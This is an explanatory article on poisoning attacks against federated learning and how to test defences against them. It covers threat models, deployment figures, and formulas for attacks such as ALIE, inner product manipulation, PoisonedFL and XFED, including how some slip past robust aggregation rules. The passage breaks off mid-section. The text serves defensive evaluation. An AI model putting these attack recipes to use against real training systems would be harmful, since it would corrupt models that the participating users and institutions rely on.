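# Robustness of Federated Learning to Poisoning and Adversarial Attacks, and How to Evaluate It Alongside Accuracy

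## How federated learning works and where it can be attacked

Federated learning trains one machine learning model on data that stays with many separate owners, called clients, which can be phones, hospitals or banks. Each client trains a copy of the model on its own data and sends a central server only its update, which is the resulting change to the model's parameters. The server combines the updates into a better model and sends it out again. McMahan, Moore and colleagues (2016) introduced the method and its name at Google in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data*. They had phones in mind, because the text people type on them is excellent training data but includes private information such as passwords.

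Keeping the data on the client protects its owner's privacy, but it also prevents the server from inspecting the examples behind an update. The server therefore has no direct way to tell whether an update came from honest training or an attacker made it up.

### One round of training

Training runs in rounds, and most systems fit the template described in *Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning* (Avent, Kairouz and colleagues, 2019). The server picks some of the available clients and sends them the current model. Each client trains the model locally, usually by stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which takes a small batch of examples, computes how the model's error on them changes with each parameter (the gradient), and adjusts the parameters slightly to reduce that error. The client then uploads its update. The server aggregates the updates it has received, applies the result to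 the global model and starts the next round. A model for phones typically needs 500 to 10,000 rounds.

The standard algorithm is Federated Averaging, or FedAvg. Write $w_t$ for the global model at round $t$, $n_k$ for the number of examples on client $k$, and $n$ for the total over the clients taking part. Client $k$ starts from $w_t$, makes one or more passes over its data and ends with its own model $w_{t+1}^k$. The server takes the weighted average:

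$$w_{t+1} = \sum_k \frac{n_k}{n}\, w_{t+1}^k$$

Averaging the clients' models is equivalent to averaging their updates $\Delta_k = w_{t+1}^k - w_t$ and adding that average to $w_t$. *Decoding FL Defenses*, by Khan, Shejwalkar and colleagues, uses this second form, but replaces the average with a general aggregation rule and scales the step by a server learning rate. This form is useful for studying attacks because many defences work by changing the aggregation rule.

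FedSGD is the simpler relative. Each client computes a single gradient $g_k$ at the current model, and the server takes one step with learning rate $\eta$:

$$w_{t+1} = w_t - \eta \sum_k \frac{n_k}{n}\, g_k$$

FedAvg becomes FedSGD when every client makes one pass over its data in a single batch. The extra local work in FedAvg reduces communication. On MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, McMahan and colleagues needed 626 rounds of FedSGD to reach 99% accuracy with evenly mixed data, and 18 rounds of FedAvg with 20 local passes and batches of ten. Daly, Eichner and colleagues (2024), in *Federated Learning in Practice*, count FedAvg and its variants among the most popular algorithms in practice. Long local training also makes honest updates vary more, which makes a malicious update easier to hide among them.

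### Phones and institutions

Cross-device training involves thousands to billions of phones or other small devices. The server samples a tiny fraction of them each round. Devices drop out constantly, and most take part only once or a few times. Cross-silo training involves two to about a hundred institutions, and normally all of them take part in every round.

Google's Android keyboard, Gboard, is the best documented cross-device case. *Federated Learning of Gboard Language Models with Differential Privacy* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) describes training with at least 6,500 phones per round for several thousand rounds, on populations it estimates at 0.8 to 16.6 million devices. A phone joins only while it is charging, idle and on Wi-Fi, according to Google's *Learn how Gboard gets better*. For one Japanese language model, *Toward provably private learning from federated data* (Daly, Xiao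 and colleagues, 2026) reports 3,000 rounds over 38 days, in which 8.5 million of the 35.5 million available devices contributed. At 6,500 phones per round, that is 19.5 million updates, or a little over two per contributing phone. An attacker with one phone would therefore get to submit about two updates, each one of 6,500 in its round.

Those figures describe Google's older system. In the new one, which Google now runs in production, phones upload encrypted training data, and the training happens inside secure hardware on the server. Daly and colleagues do not discuss poisoning of this design. It seems that a phone can no longer forge an update, because it doesn't compute one, but it can still upload bad data.

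Apple's Siri, which surveys usually name as a second deployment, is a weaker example than it appears. Paulik, Seigel and colleagues (2021), who built Apple's system, write in *Federated Evaluation and Tuning for On-Device Personalization* that they designed it to evaluate and tune the settings of a speech personalisation algorithm across devices, and that federated learning was not their main focus. The usual cross-silo example is WeBank, a Chinese online bank, which uses federated learning for the credit rating of small businesses, according to Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025) in *SoK*, a survey and benchmark of poisoning attacks.

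Avent and colleagues point out that an adversary with a single client may be insignificant among phones but have an enormous effect among institutions. If ten banks train a model together, a malicious one supplies a tenth of the updates in every round and can adjust its attack as training goes on.

### Heterogeneous data

Textbook machine learning assumes that all training examples come independently from one distribution ("IID" data). Federated clients break this assumption because different people type different things and different hospitals see different patients. When data is heterogeneous, or non-IID, honest clients send updates that point in different directions.

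Researchers seldom have real clients to experiment on, so they take a public dataset and deal it out to simulated ones. McMahan and colleagues sorted the MNIST digits by label, cut them into 200 pieces and gave each of 100 clients two pieces, so that most clients saw only two digits. Hsu, Qi and Brown (2019), in *Measuring the Effects of Non-Identical Data Distribution for Federated Visual Classification*, replaced this all-or-nothing split with a dial. For each client they draw a mix of classes $q$ at random from a Dirichlet distribution, a standard distribution over sets of proportions:

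$$q \sim \mathrm{Dir}(\alpha p)$$

Here $p$ is the overall mix of classes, and $\alpha$ controls how closely each client's mix matches it. A very large $\alpha$ gives every client the overall mix; as $\alpha$ approaches zero, each client ends up with a single class. Suppose there are ten equally common classes and two examples are picked at random from one client. They share a class 10% of the time if the client's mix is even, 18% at $\alpha = 10$, 55% at $\alpha = 1$ and 92% at $\alpha = 0.1$.

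Skewed data can severely reduce accuracy even without an attacker. Hsu and colleagues split CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, among 100 clients. With five clients per round, each making one pass over its data, FedAvg's accuracy fell to around 35% as each client's data approached a single class, compared with 86% for ordinary training on the pooled data. Adding momentum, a running accumulation of past updates, at the server kept accuracy above 75%. Measuring the damage from an attack on skewed data therefore requires the attack-free accuracy for the same split.

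A reported $\alpha$ also means little unless we know how the data was split. *Heterogeneity-Guided Client Sampling* (2023) uses another common method, which divides each class's examples among the clients in proportions drawn from a Dirichlet distribution. Clients then differ in how much data they hold as well as in their mix of classes. The same $\alpha$ also gives a different amount of skew under each method. Hsu's formula divides $\alpha$ across the classes, while the class-by-class method applies the full $\alpha$ to each client's share, so with ten balanced classes and many clients, $\alpha = 0.5$ in the class-by-class method gives about as much skew as $\alpha = 5$ in Hsu's.

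Both recipes vary only which labels a client has and how many, so they do not reproduce differences between scanners or ways of writing. Natural differences between clients do not always hurt training. When McMahan and colleagues trained a model on Shakespeare with one client per speaking role, FedAvg reached its target accuracy in 41 rounds, compared with 192 when the same text was shuffled and divided evenly among clients. They guessed that a few roles with a great many lines made local training unusually useful.

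### Why the average is fragile

Suppose ten clients each send one number and the server averages them. Nine honest clients send 1.0, and the average should be 1. If the tenth sends −19, the sum is 9 − 19 = −10 and the mean is −1, so the model moves as far as it should have, but in the opposite direction. The attacker can move the mean to any target $T$ by sending $10T - 9$. A real update has millions of parameters, and the attacker can do this to all of them at once.

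The median, the middle value, stays at 1 whatever the tenth client sends, which is the basic idea behind robust aggregation rules. It protects somewhat less well when clients hold heterogeneous data, because their honest values then differ. If the nine honest values run from −1 to 3 in steps of 0.5, their mean and median are both still 1. An attacker who sends −1, a value that one honest client also sent, lowers the mean to 0.8 and the median slightly further, to 0.75. The median's advantage is that it stays at 0.75 even if the attacker sends −19, while the mean keeps falling as the attacker's value falls.

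Some production systems do more than average the updates. To protect privacy, Gboard's training clips each update, shrinking it if its overall size exceeds a limit, and adds noise to the total. A size limit would stop the −19, but in the algorithm that Xu and colleagues published, the clipping runs on the phone, so an attacker who controls a phone can skip it unless something else enforces the limit. For two of the models, they also used secure aggregation, a cryptographic protocol that shows the server only the sum of the updates. This prevents the server from computing a median or looking for outliers.

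### Where attacks enter

The client's data is the earliest point of attack. In **data poisoning**, the attacker corrupts the training examples, for instance by relabelling them, but leaves the training software unchanged, so the client runs its normal training on corrupted data. This suits an attacker who can influence what a device records but cannot tamper with the software.

An attacker who controls the client's software can also alter the update itself, which is called **model poisoning**. During local training, the attacker can change the learning rate, the number of passes over the data or the objective. At upload, the attacker can replace the honest result with something else, such as the true update with its sign reversed. Zhang and colleagues separately classify attacks that use other clients' updates, obtained by eavesdropping or collusion, to build a malicious update that resembles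 the honest ones. The worst case is a Byzantine client, a term from distributed computing for a participant that may send anything, whether through malice or a fault.

Poisoned data distorts the update a client sends, so data poisoning is a special case of model poisoning. It is less clear whether poisoned data can reproduce any forged update. Avent and colleagues conjectured that model poisoning is provably stronger but knew of no formal proof. Many attacks on federated systems combine the two.

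Data poisoning and model poisoning can each serve different goals. An untargeted attack lowers accuracy on all inputs, while a targeted attack causes chosen errors on chosen inputs. A **backdoor** is a targeted attack with a trigger. Inputs that carry the trigger get the attacker's label, and the model handles everything else normally, so a backdoor barely changes ordinary test accuracy. Avent and colleagues give the example of adding a small visual mark to training pictures of green cars, which teaches the model to call any marked green car a bird. The trigger can also be a feature the pictures already have, so that the model calls every green car a bird without any added mark. Avent and colleagues treat "targeted" and "backdoor" as synonyms, while Khan and colleagues make backdoors one kind of targeted attack, which is the more useful convention.

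The last point of attack is the finished model. An **adversarial example** is an input that an attacker has altered slightly, often too slightly for a person to notice, so that a trained model gets it wrong. This kind of attack, called an evasion attack, requires no access to training and also works on models trained in a single data centre. If the attacker knows the model's parameters, image classifiers that weren't specially trained to resist such attacks often drop to zero accuracy on standard benchmarks. Federated learning makes the parameters easy to get, because the server sends the model to every client it selects, including any the attacker owns.

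An attacker who took over the server could do all of this at will, but research on poisoning generally assumes an honest server. Attacks that extract clients' private data from their updates are a separate subject with their own defences.

### Two meanings of "robustness"

Much of the federated learning literature uses "robust" to describe properties unrelated to attacks. McMahan and colleagues call FedAvg robust to unbalanced and non-IID data, meaning that it still converges. When the data was split so that each client had examples of two digits, FedAvg converged in 173 rounds, compared with 18 for evenly mixed data, and some FedAvg settings needed more rounds than FedSGD. However, a single malicious client can set FedAvg's average to any value.

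Some recent work still uses "robustness" in the older sense. *Benchmark Evaluation of Federated Learning on Multi-organ Images* (Mao, Tian and colleagues, 2026) compares 20 algorithms on 22 medical datasets and presents the benchmark as a way to judge "performance and robustness" in the clinic. It addresses variation between hospitals, scanners and diseases but includes no malicious clients, so a high rank doesn't show that an algorithm resists poisoning. The two kinds of robustness can even conflict, because an aggregation rule that discards unusual updates to keep attackers out will also tend to discard updates from an honest hospital with unusual patients.

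## Stating the threat model

A threat model states what the attacker wants, knows and can do. A defence that works when one phone in ten thousand is malicious may fail when one in five is, so readers learn little from a claim of robustness unless they know which attacker the testers assumed. Researchers who assumed different attackers have reached opposite conclusions about whether poisoning seriously threatens real federated systems.

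### What to specify

*Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025) sets out the current taxonomy of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which classifies attacks by the type of AI system, the stage of its life cycle, and the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. For predictive AI, the category that includes classifiers, the index lists model poisoning under availability violations, integrity violations and supply-chain attacks, with a different identifier each time. The term "model poisoning" therefore identifies a technique but not the attacker's goal. Anyone copying the identifiers into a test plan should check them first, because NIST's web page for the report lists an error on the page where the index begins.

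A statement of the attacker's goal should also specify how much lost accuracy counts as damage. Shejwalkar, Houmansadr and colleagues (2021), in *Back to the Drawing Board*, point out that a rival company could gain from lowering a model's accuracy from 85% to around 80%. The victim might never notice, because it has no way of knowing that 85% was achievable.

A threat model specifies whether the attacker knows the current global model, the aggregation rule, the honest clients' updates and their data. The server sends the global model to each client it selects. Clients ordinarily cannot see each other's updates, although many published attacks assume that the attacker can. It is cautious to assume that the attacker knows the aggregation rule.

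The attacker's capability covers whether they can only corrupt training data or can also alter model updates, and whether they do so once before training or in every round. The threat model must also state the share of malicious clients, how often the server selects them, and whether they coordinate. For example, one person running a thousand fake phones can coordinate them perfectly, but copies of a virus can't coordinate if they never contact each other.

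Finally, a threat model has to state whether the server is trusted. *Upholding Robustness in Federated Learning* (Raj P V, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) lists what a malicious server could do: change the global model, interfere with aggregation and, without secure aggregation, read each client's update. The usual assumption that the server is honest limits how many clients an attacker could plausibly control. According to Shejwalkar and colleagues, someone who controlled more than a tenth of an app's users would most plausibly be an insider at the company, who could probably take over the server as well.

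### From a share of clients to attackers in a round

Suppose the server picks $n$ clients at random from a large population and a share $p$ of that population is malicious. The chance that a round contains at least one attacker is

$$1-(1-p)^n$$

If 0.1% of clients are compromised and each round samples 50 clients, a round has a 4.9% chance of including at least one compromised client, which amounts to about 24 rounds in a run of 500. If 0.01% are compromised, the chance is 0.5%, or two or three rounds.

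Attackers are present in far more rounds when the rounds are larger. Gboard's training used at least 6,500 phones per round. At that size, attackers who control 0.01% of all clients appear in 48% of rounds, and those who control 0.1% appear in nearly every round. Their average share of each round stays the same, so appearing more often matters little if the server limits the size of updates, but it matters a lot if the server takes a plain average without a limit.

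When a large share of clients is malicious, random sampling can put more attackers in a round than the defence tolerates. If 20% of clients are malicious, a round of 50 contains ten attackers on average, but 11 or more in 42% of rounds, 13 or more in 19%, and 15 or more in 6%. A defence that tolerates up to ten attackers therefore faces too many in about two rounds out of five, and one that tolerates 14 still faces too many in about 30 rounds of a 500-round run. The defence's guarantee does not cover those rounds, although the model may not collapse in them.

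All of this assumes every client is equally likely to take part. Phones join Gboard's training only while charging, idle and on Wi-Fi, so an attacker who leaves a rack of phones plugged in all day may have them selected disproportionately often. It is safer to state the attacker's share of *selected* clients. When the clients are institutions, they are usually not randomly selected at all.

### The case that production systems are fairly robust

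Shejwalkar and colleagues argued that researchers had been testing against attackers that could not exist in practice. Studies of untargeted poisoning typically assumed that 20% to 50% of clients were malicious. For an app with a billion installations, an attacker would have to control 250 million phones to reach even 25%.

"Back to the Drawing Board" combines the attacker's capability, knowledge and timing into eight possible threat models and keeps two. The first attacker corrupts the data on its devices once, before training, and never sees the model. The second breaks into the client software, sees the global model whenever the server selects one of its devices, and adapts its forged updates as training proceeds. The paper estimates that the first could realistically compromise at most 0.1% of clients and the second at most 0.01%. These limits are informed guesses based on surveys and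 discussions among federated learning experts, not counts of compromised devices.

The argument for such low numbers is mostly economic. An attacker could buy phones at about $25 each, but would then have to break their security, avoid Google's checks for tampered devices and keep malicious code working as the app changed. Someone able to do this could make money more directly by stealing logins or committing advertising fraud.

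This argument is weaker for small populations. For a billion phones, 0.01% is 100,000 devices, which would cost $2.5 million. But Gboard trains separate models for different languages, and Xu and colleagues estimated that the populations for the models they trained ranged from 0.8 to 16.6 million devices. For the smallest population, 0.01% is 80 phones, which would cost $2,000, and even 1% would cost only $200,000. Labour would add to the cost, but an attacker who controls 1% of devices no longer looks absurd.

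The experiments used three datasets: FEMNIST (handwritten letters and digits), CIFAR-10 and Purchase (shopping records in 100 classes). The data attacker flipped labels, and the other attacker forged updates designed to increase the model's error. With a plain average, Shejwalkar and colleagues summarise the results as follows:

| Dataset | Clients | Selected per round | Accuracy without attack | Data poisoning, 0.1% of clients | Model poisoning, 0.01% of clients |
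|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FEMNIST | 34,000 | 50 | 83.4% | 81.4% | 73.4% |
| CIFAR-10 | 1,000 | 25 | 86.6% | 85.1% | 82.9% |
| Purchase | 5,000 | 25 | 85.4% | 85.3% | 76.4% |

Their detailed results disagree with this summary, giving FEMNIST losses of about 5 points for data poisoning and 2 for model poisoning.

Simple defences did much better. At the realistic shares, no attack lowered accuracy by more than about one point when the server used any of three rules: norm-bounding, which shrinks any update above a size limit; trimmed mean, which drops the highest and lowest values of each parameter; or Multi-Krum, which keeps updates that lie close to one another. Most losses stayed below one point even with 1% of clients malicious. In a 5,000-round run with 0.1% of clients forging updates, accuracy fell by less than 5 points with norm-bounding and did not fall with the other two. They concluded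 that norm-bounding, which needs little more computation than averaging, is enough for production systems, and that even the plain average is "highly robust".

The conclusion about norm-bounding is much better supported than the one about the plain average. Losses of 9 or 10 points are larger than the drop the paper calls significant for a real service. The paper also scores each run by its best accuracy in any round. It says that a single selected attacker can wreck a plain average with an enormous update, but at a 0.01% share with 50 clients per round, the first attacker is selected after about 200 rounds on average. By then the model may already have had its best round, so the score can partly reflect how late the attack came. With thousands of phones per round, an attacker would be selected almost immediately. The CIFAR-10 figure is also odd because 0.01% of 1,000 clients is a tenth of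 a client.

For institutions such as banks and hospitals, Shejwalkar and colleagues ruled out forged updates by argument, not experiment. These institutions sign contracts and employ professionals to maintain their software, so an attacker would have to break in and maintain access. They tested only poisoned data from some of the institutions' users, and found negligible effects even with a plain average. But contracts do not prevent faults such as a broken data pipeline, which can make a hospital send useless updates every round. As Shejwalkar and colleagues note, a server trying to detect bad updates cannot distinguish faults from attacks.

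### Fake clients

Shejwalkar and colleagues assumed that production systems already keep out fake accounts. *MPAF* (Cao and Gong, 2022) dropped this assumption. Its attacker registers fake clients instead of compromising real ones, and the fake clients all push the global model towards a model chosen for its low accuracy. *Fake or Compromised?* (2024) places this attack at one end of a spectrum of cost and impact because it requires the least knowledge and ability. A laptop running Android emulators could supply the fake clients if the service cannot tell emulators from real phones.

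Xie, Fang and Gong (2024), in *Model Poisoning Attacks to Federated Learning via Multi-Round Consistency*, made fake clients far more damaging. They found that the effects of earlier attacks partly cancel out across rounds. From one round to the next, the MPAF attack reversed the direction in which it pushed more than 35% of the model's parameters.

Their attack, PoisonedFL, fixes the direction once. It draws a random vector $s$ of plus and minus ones, one for each parameter, and every fake client $i$ sends the update

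$$g_i^t = k^t \odot s$$

in every round $t$. Here $k^t$ holds the size of the push on each parameter, and $\odot$ means multiplying entry by entry. Even if a defence weakens each push, the pushes add up over hundreds of rounds.

The attacker doesn't need to know the defence, because it can use the global model to work out whether the attack is getting through. It estimates the typical sizes in honest updates from the last change in the global model and copies their pattern. It also counts how many parameters have moved in the direction $s$ over the past 50 rounds. If the server were filtering out the fake updates, about half would match $s$ by chance. When the count is not significantly above half, the attacker cuts the overall size factor of its updates by 30% to make them look less suspicious.

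Xie and colleagues tested this with 1,200 genuine clients and 240 fake ones, selecting a tenth of them each round. On MNIST, the error rate under Multi-Krum rose from 2% to 75%, compared with 3% under MPAF. Under norm-bounding it reached 90%, which is what random guessing gives with ten classes. On CIFAR-10, fake clients numbering 5% of the genuine ones were enough to break every defence they tried except Multi-Krum and FLAME, a defence that filters outlying updates. (They count fake clients relative to genuine ones, so their "20%" is 16.7% of all clients. Comparisons between papers need the same denominator.)

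PoisonedFL needs regular access to recent global models, which the attacker gets only when the server selects one of its clients. This is practically guaranteed with 240 fake clients and 144 clients selected per round. If fake clients made up only 0.01% of all clients and the server selected 50 per round, it would happen about once in 200 rounds, leaving the attacker with almost no recent models to use. Xie and colleagues also concede that fake clients are much harder to insert into a group of verified banks or hospitals.

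### Attackers that never communicate

Mouri, Ridowan and Adnan (2026), in *XFED*, agree that coordinating a huge number of hijacked phones is impractical, and they expect identity checks to catch many fake ones. They instead propose malware that runs on each device without coordination. They call an attack non-collusive if no compromised client shares information with another, or with a control server, while preparing its update. The updates still push the model in the same direction because every copy of the malware runs the same code.

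Each copy trains normally on its device's data and then adds a push in the reverse direction. It scales the push based on the typical size and variability of past changes in the global model, which is meant to keep it just within the range a defence would accept.

With 20 malicious clients out of 100 on MNIST, XFED reduced accuracy by 12 points under Multi-Krum and by 79 under FLAME. FLTrust was the best defence, with a loss of 7 points. Its server trains on a small clean dataset of its own and gives more weight to client updates that resemble the resulting update. In a simulation closer to training on phones, with 10,000 clients and 1% selected per round, accuracy on Purchase fell by 40 points under Multi-Krum and by 3 under FLTrust.

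Mouri and colleagues also re-tested PoisonedFL and found it much weaker. On MNIST it lowered Multi-Krum's accuracy by 5 points and FLTrust's by 7, compared with 73 and 85 in the original experiments. They say the attack is sensitive to its settings and poorly suited to institutions. Their MNIST test had 100 clients with evenly mixed data, all taking part in every round, while the original had over a thousand clients with skewed data. In their simulation with 10,000 clients, PoisonedFL lowered Multi-Krum's accuracy by 41 points but FLAME's by only 4. A test that includes only one of these two attacks could therefore make a defence look much better than it is.

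XFED is hard to carry out on phones because it assumes that each infected device sees the global model in every round, and by default it uses the last eight changes to that model. In the Japanese keyboard training that Daly and colleagues described, a contributing phone took part a little over twice on average. Unless the server sends every model to every phone, the malware would have to get the missing ones from elsewhere, and sharing them between infected phones would break XFED's rule against communication. Most of the XFED experiments instead simulate institutions, where each client sees the model in every round, but malware would then have to infect a fifth of the participating organisations.

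### How much the two sides disagree

Mouri and colleagues explicitly reject the conclusion that plain averaging is sufficient. But their experiments cover shares of malicious clients from 1% to 30%, and those of Xie and colleagues cover 1% to 20%. The lowest share in either range is 100 times the 0.01% that Shejwalkar and colleagues consider realistic for forged updates. The results are mostly compatible, since simple defences hold when attackers are very rare and often fail when attackers make up 5% or more of clients. The researchers disagree mainly about how many clients an attacker can control.

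Neither side bases its estimate on a documented poisoning of a deployed federated system. The attack on Gboard that Mouri and colleagues describe is hypothetical. They cite real malware such as Triada and Joker, which infected Android phones, and Stuxnet, which sabotaged industrial equipment. These cases show that silent infection is possible, but not that anyone has used it to corrupt federated training. A lack of reported cases would not show that such poisoning hasn't happened, since an operator could easily miss a loss of a few points.

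A tester therefore has to use judgement to choose a share, and it is sensible to test both a realistic share and a pessimistic one and report both results.

### Two worked examples

The table gives threat models for a phone keyboard trained like Gboard and for ten hospitals training a diagnostic model together. The values are illustrative.

| | Phone keyboard | Ten hospitals |
|---|---|---|
| **Goal** | Lower next-word accuracy for everyone; separately, a backdoor on a chosen phrase | Lower overall accuracy; separately, missed diagnoses of one chosen disease |
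| **Knowledge** | Aggregation rule; own data; global model only in rounds that include one of the attacker's phones | Aggregation rule; own patients' data; global model in every round |
| **Capability** | Corrupted typing data, or forged updates | Corrupted records, or forged updates |
| **Share** | Realistic: 0.1% corrupting data, 0.01% forging updates. Pessimistic: 1% forging updates | Realistic: one hospital. Pessimistic: two |
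| **Attackers per round** | With 6,500 phones, on average 6.5, 0.65 and 65 | Exactly one or two |
| **Coordination** | Full, as if one person ran all the phones | None with one hospital; with two, test both with and without |
| **Server** | Honest, but sees only the sum of the updates | Honest, and sees each hospital's update |

The pessimistic keyboard case allows for fake phones that get past identity checks and for languages with few users. Secure aggregation rules out a median or Multi-Krum, so a good result for either would not apply to this system. A limit on the size of updates remains possible, but the test should check whether a phone that skips the limit can still get its update accepted.

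Two bad hospitals make up 20% of every round, a share that looks implausible for a billion phones. The realistic case should include both a malicious hospital and an honest one whose software has failed. It should also include an honest hospital with unusual patients, to check that the defence does not reject its updates along with the attacker's.

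## Choosing attacks that lower overall accuracy

A threat model limits what an attacker can do, but the tester must still choose what the simulated attacker sends. An attack that is easy to stop can make a weak defence look strong. Khan and colleagues surveyed 50 papers on defences and found that about 40% used simplistic attacks.

In the formulas below, a round has $n$ clients, of which $m$ are malicious. The mean and standard deviation of the honest updates, computed separately for each parameter, are $\mu$ and $\sigma$.

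### Attacks that ignore the other clients

In label flipping, the attacker renumbers the labels in its own training data and then trains normally. With $L$ classes numbered from 0, each label $l$ becomes

$$L - 1 - l$$

so among handwritten digits a 0 becomes a 9 and a 1 becomes an 8. The attacker needs only its own data, and nobody designed the attack to defeat a particular defence. It often does little. Fang, Cao and colleagues (2019), in *Local Model Poisoning Attacks to Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning*, tried it with 20 malicious clients out of 100. On MNIST, a neural network's error rate under trimmed mean rose from 6% to 7%, though under the median it went from 6% to 16%. On a set of tissue images from cancer patients, the error under trimmed mean more than doubled, from 17% to 37%.

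The term "label flipping" also covers other relabelling schemes, such as assigning random labels or a single label the attacker chooses. Zhang and colleagues use a targeted version in their benchmark, so their label-flipping results do not measure the untargeted attack.

"Gaussian noise" refers to two quite different attacks. In the version that Zhang and colleagues describe, the attacker sends pure noise centred on zero:

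$$g_{mal} \sim \mathcal{N}(0, \tau^2 I)$$

This attack requires no knowledge, and with a large $\tau$ it ruins a plain average. Fang and colleagues instead fitted a normal distribution to each parameter across all the clients' models and drew the malicious values from it. Their attacker needs to see every client's model, but the values it sends have the same mean and spread as those of an honest model. On MNIST, this attack raised the error by at most one point.

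Sign flipping reverses the client's own honest update $g$:

$$g_{mal} = -\lambda g$$

If a share $p$ of clients flips the sign of their updates and scales them by $\lambda$, the plain average shrinks to roughly $1 - p(1+\lambda)$ times its honest value. With 20% malicious clients and $\lambda = 1$, the average is 0.6 times its honest value, so the model still moves in the right direction, but more slowly. Reversing that direction requires $\lambda$ above 4, and updates four times the normal size are easy to spot. According to Zhang and colleagues, Krum, Multi-Krum, the median and the geometric median all defend effectively against both noise and sign flipping.

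### Staying within the honest spread

Stronger attacks usually start from the honest mean and add a push in a direction $p$:

$$g_{mal} = \mu + \gamma p$$

*Combining Differential Privacy and Byzantine Resilience in Distributed SGD* (2021) writes two of the best-known attacks, ALIE and inner product manipulation, in this form. The attacker keeps $\gamma$ small enough that the result looks no more unusual than an honest update, so a server that rejects it must also reject honest clients. All the malicious clients push in the same direction. Random differences between honest clients mostly cancel out, so their total over $T$ rounds grows only as $\sqrt{T}$, while a push in a constant direction grows as $T$. After 500 rounds, the random differences have grown by a factor of about 22 and the push by a factor of 500.

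Papers disagree on how well these pushes add up across rounds. *Byzantine-Robust Learning on Heterogeneous Datasets via Bucketing* (Karimireddy, He and Jaggi, 2020) describes both attacks as a small, consistent bias that accumulates. The PoisonedFL paper describes ALIE as consistent only within a round. ALIE's push does keep its sign, because a standard deviation is never negative, but a push against the honest mean changes direction whenever that mean does.

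### A Little Is Enough

Baruch, Baruch and Goldberg (2019), in *A Little Is Enough*, calculated how far malicious clients can move a parameter and still control its median. Their attack, ALIE, relies on honest clients that happen to lie even further out than the malicious value. Take 50 clients, 12 of them malicious. A majority is 26, so the attackers need 14 honest clients beyond their value. That leaves 24 of the 38 honest clients on the near side, and the malicious value should therefore sit at the 24/38 quantile, or 0.63. If honest values follow a normal distribution, this quantile is about 0.34 standard deviations from the mean. In general,

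$$s = \left\lfloor \tfrac{n}{2} + 1 \right\rfloor - m, \qquad z = \Phi^{-1}\!\left(\frac{n-m-s}{n-m}\right)$$

where $\Phi^{-1}$ gives the normal quantile. The attacker may send any value in the interval $(\mu - z\sigma,\ \mu + z\sigma)$ and normally picks one end of it for every parameter.

A shift of a third of a standard deviation is small, but it can do harm because it applies to every parameter at once. It harms the median more than a plain average, which moves by only 12/50 of that distance, or 0.08 standard deviations. A correct implementation of ALIE may therefore barely damage an undefended average.

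The same update gets past Krum, which adopts the single update closest to its neighbours, for a geometric reason. Suppose a model has $d$ parameters that vary independently with the same standard deviation. The squared distance between two honest updates is then about $2d\sigma^2$, because both contain noise. The squared distance between the malicious update and an honest one is about $(1 + z^2)d\sigma^2$, or $1.11d\sigma^2$ in the example. The malicious update is closer to the honest clients than they are to each other. Bulyan, a rule that runs Krum repeatedly and then trims the result, inherits the weakness. (Its guarantee requires at least $4m+3$ clients, so 12 attackers among 50 already put it one client short.)

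The attacker does not need to know the aggregation rule or see honest updates. If it has at least two clients in the round, it can first train honestly on them and estimate $\mu$ and $\sigma$ from the results. For the phone keyboard with 0.01% of phones forging updates, the attacker has two or more clients in only about one round in seven. In a round with only one, it could split that phone's data into parts, but the parts would probably differ less than the data on two people's phones.

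Two printed versions of the formula contain errors. The first version of *A Little Is Enough* uses the fraction $(n-s)/n$, which counts the attackers as honest. In the example this gives $z = 0.58$, so only about 11 honest clients would lie beyond the malicious value, too few to make it the median. Karimireddy and colleagues use the fraction given above. The preprint by Zhang and colleagues has the correct fraction but prints both ends of the interval as $\mu - z\sigma$.

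### Inner product manipulation

Robust aggregation rules generally guarantee that their output stays within some distance of the honest mean. In *Fall of Empires*, Xie, Koyejo and Gupta (2019) pointed out that for training to make progress, the inner product of the output and the true gradient must also be non-negative. As training converges, the true gradient shrinks towards zero while the noise in honest updates remains, so this inner product can be negative even when the output is close to the honest mean.

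Their attack, inner product manipulation (IPM), sends the honest mean reversed:

$$g_{mal} = -\frac{\epsilon}{n-m} \sum_{i\ \text{honest}} g_i = -\epsilon\mu$$

The size of $\epsilon$ determines which defence the attack defeats. A large $\epsilon$ defeats the median by putting all the malicious values on the wrong side of the honest ones. In the paper's example, three honest clients send −0.1, 0.1 and 0.3, with a mean of 0.1, and two malicious clients send −4 and −2. The median is −0.1, so the model moves in the opposite direction to the honest mean. Krum would reject such values, so against Krum the attacker uses a small $\epsilon$, which places a tight group of identical updates near zero, not far from the honest ones.

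The theorems behind the attack cover cases where slightly fewer than half of the clients are attackers. In the paper's first experiment, 12 of 25 workers are malicious in the test of the median and 11 of 25 in the test of Krum. These results show that the guarantees have a gap, but they are poor evidence of what attackers could do with 10% or 20% of clients.

Karimireddy and colleagues set $\epsilon$ to 0.1, as does *Combining Differential Privacy and Byzantine Resilience in Distributed SGD*. With 12 attackers among 50 clients, this shrinks a plain average to 74% of the honest clients' average but does not change its direction. Reversing the direction takes an $\epsilon$ above 3.2. A paper that reports "IPM" only at 0.1 has tested only the version meant for Krum. The tester should also check that the code divides by the number of honest clients. Zhang and colleagues' printed formula omits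 that division, which would make the attack 38 times as strong with 38 honest clients.

IPM assumes that the attacker knows the mean of the honest clients' updates. An attacker with one client can only use its own update in place of that mean, which reduces IPM to sign flipping.

### Heterogeneous data and Mimic

Heterogeneous data widens the spread of honest updates, so an attacker can push further while staying within that spread. If $\sigma$ doubles, ALIE's push doubles, but the honest mean it opposes may not grow.

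Heterogeneous data also weakens some defences even without an attacker. Karimireddy and colleagues give the example of an odd number of clients, about half of which hold +1 and the rest −1. The mean is close to 0, but the median is +1 or −1, depending on which group has one more member, so a single attacker can determine the median. They also trained on MNIST with no attackers, using data in which some digits were much rarer than others. When each client held only a narrow range of digits, a plain average reached 99% accuracy, while Krum reached 90% and the median 80% because the models trained with these robust rules had learned only the common digits.

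They proved that this problem has no general solution. If a share $\delta$ of clients is malicious and the honest clients' gradients have an average squared distance of up to $\zeta^2$ from their mean, any training method in some cases leaves an error of at least order $\delta\zeta^2$, because the server cannot distinguish an attacker from an honest client with unusual data. The bound does not apply if one model can fit every client's data at once, which they expect of sufficiently large models.

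Their attack, Mimic, exploits this ambiguity directly. Every malicious client copies the update of one honest client $i_\star$:

$$g_{mal} = g_{i_\star}$$

No filter can tell the copies from the original, and the model drifts towards that client's data. To choose the target, the attacker watches for about one pass over the data and finds the direction $v$ in which honest updates vary most. It then picks the client that lies furthest along it:

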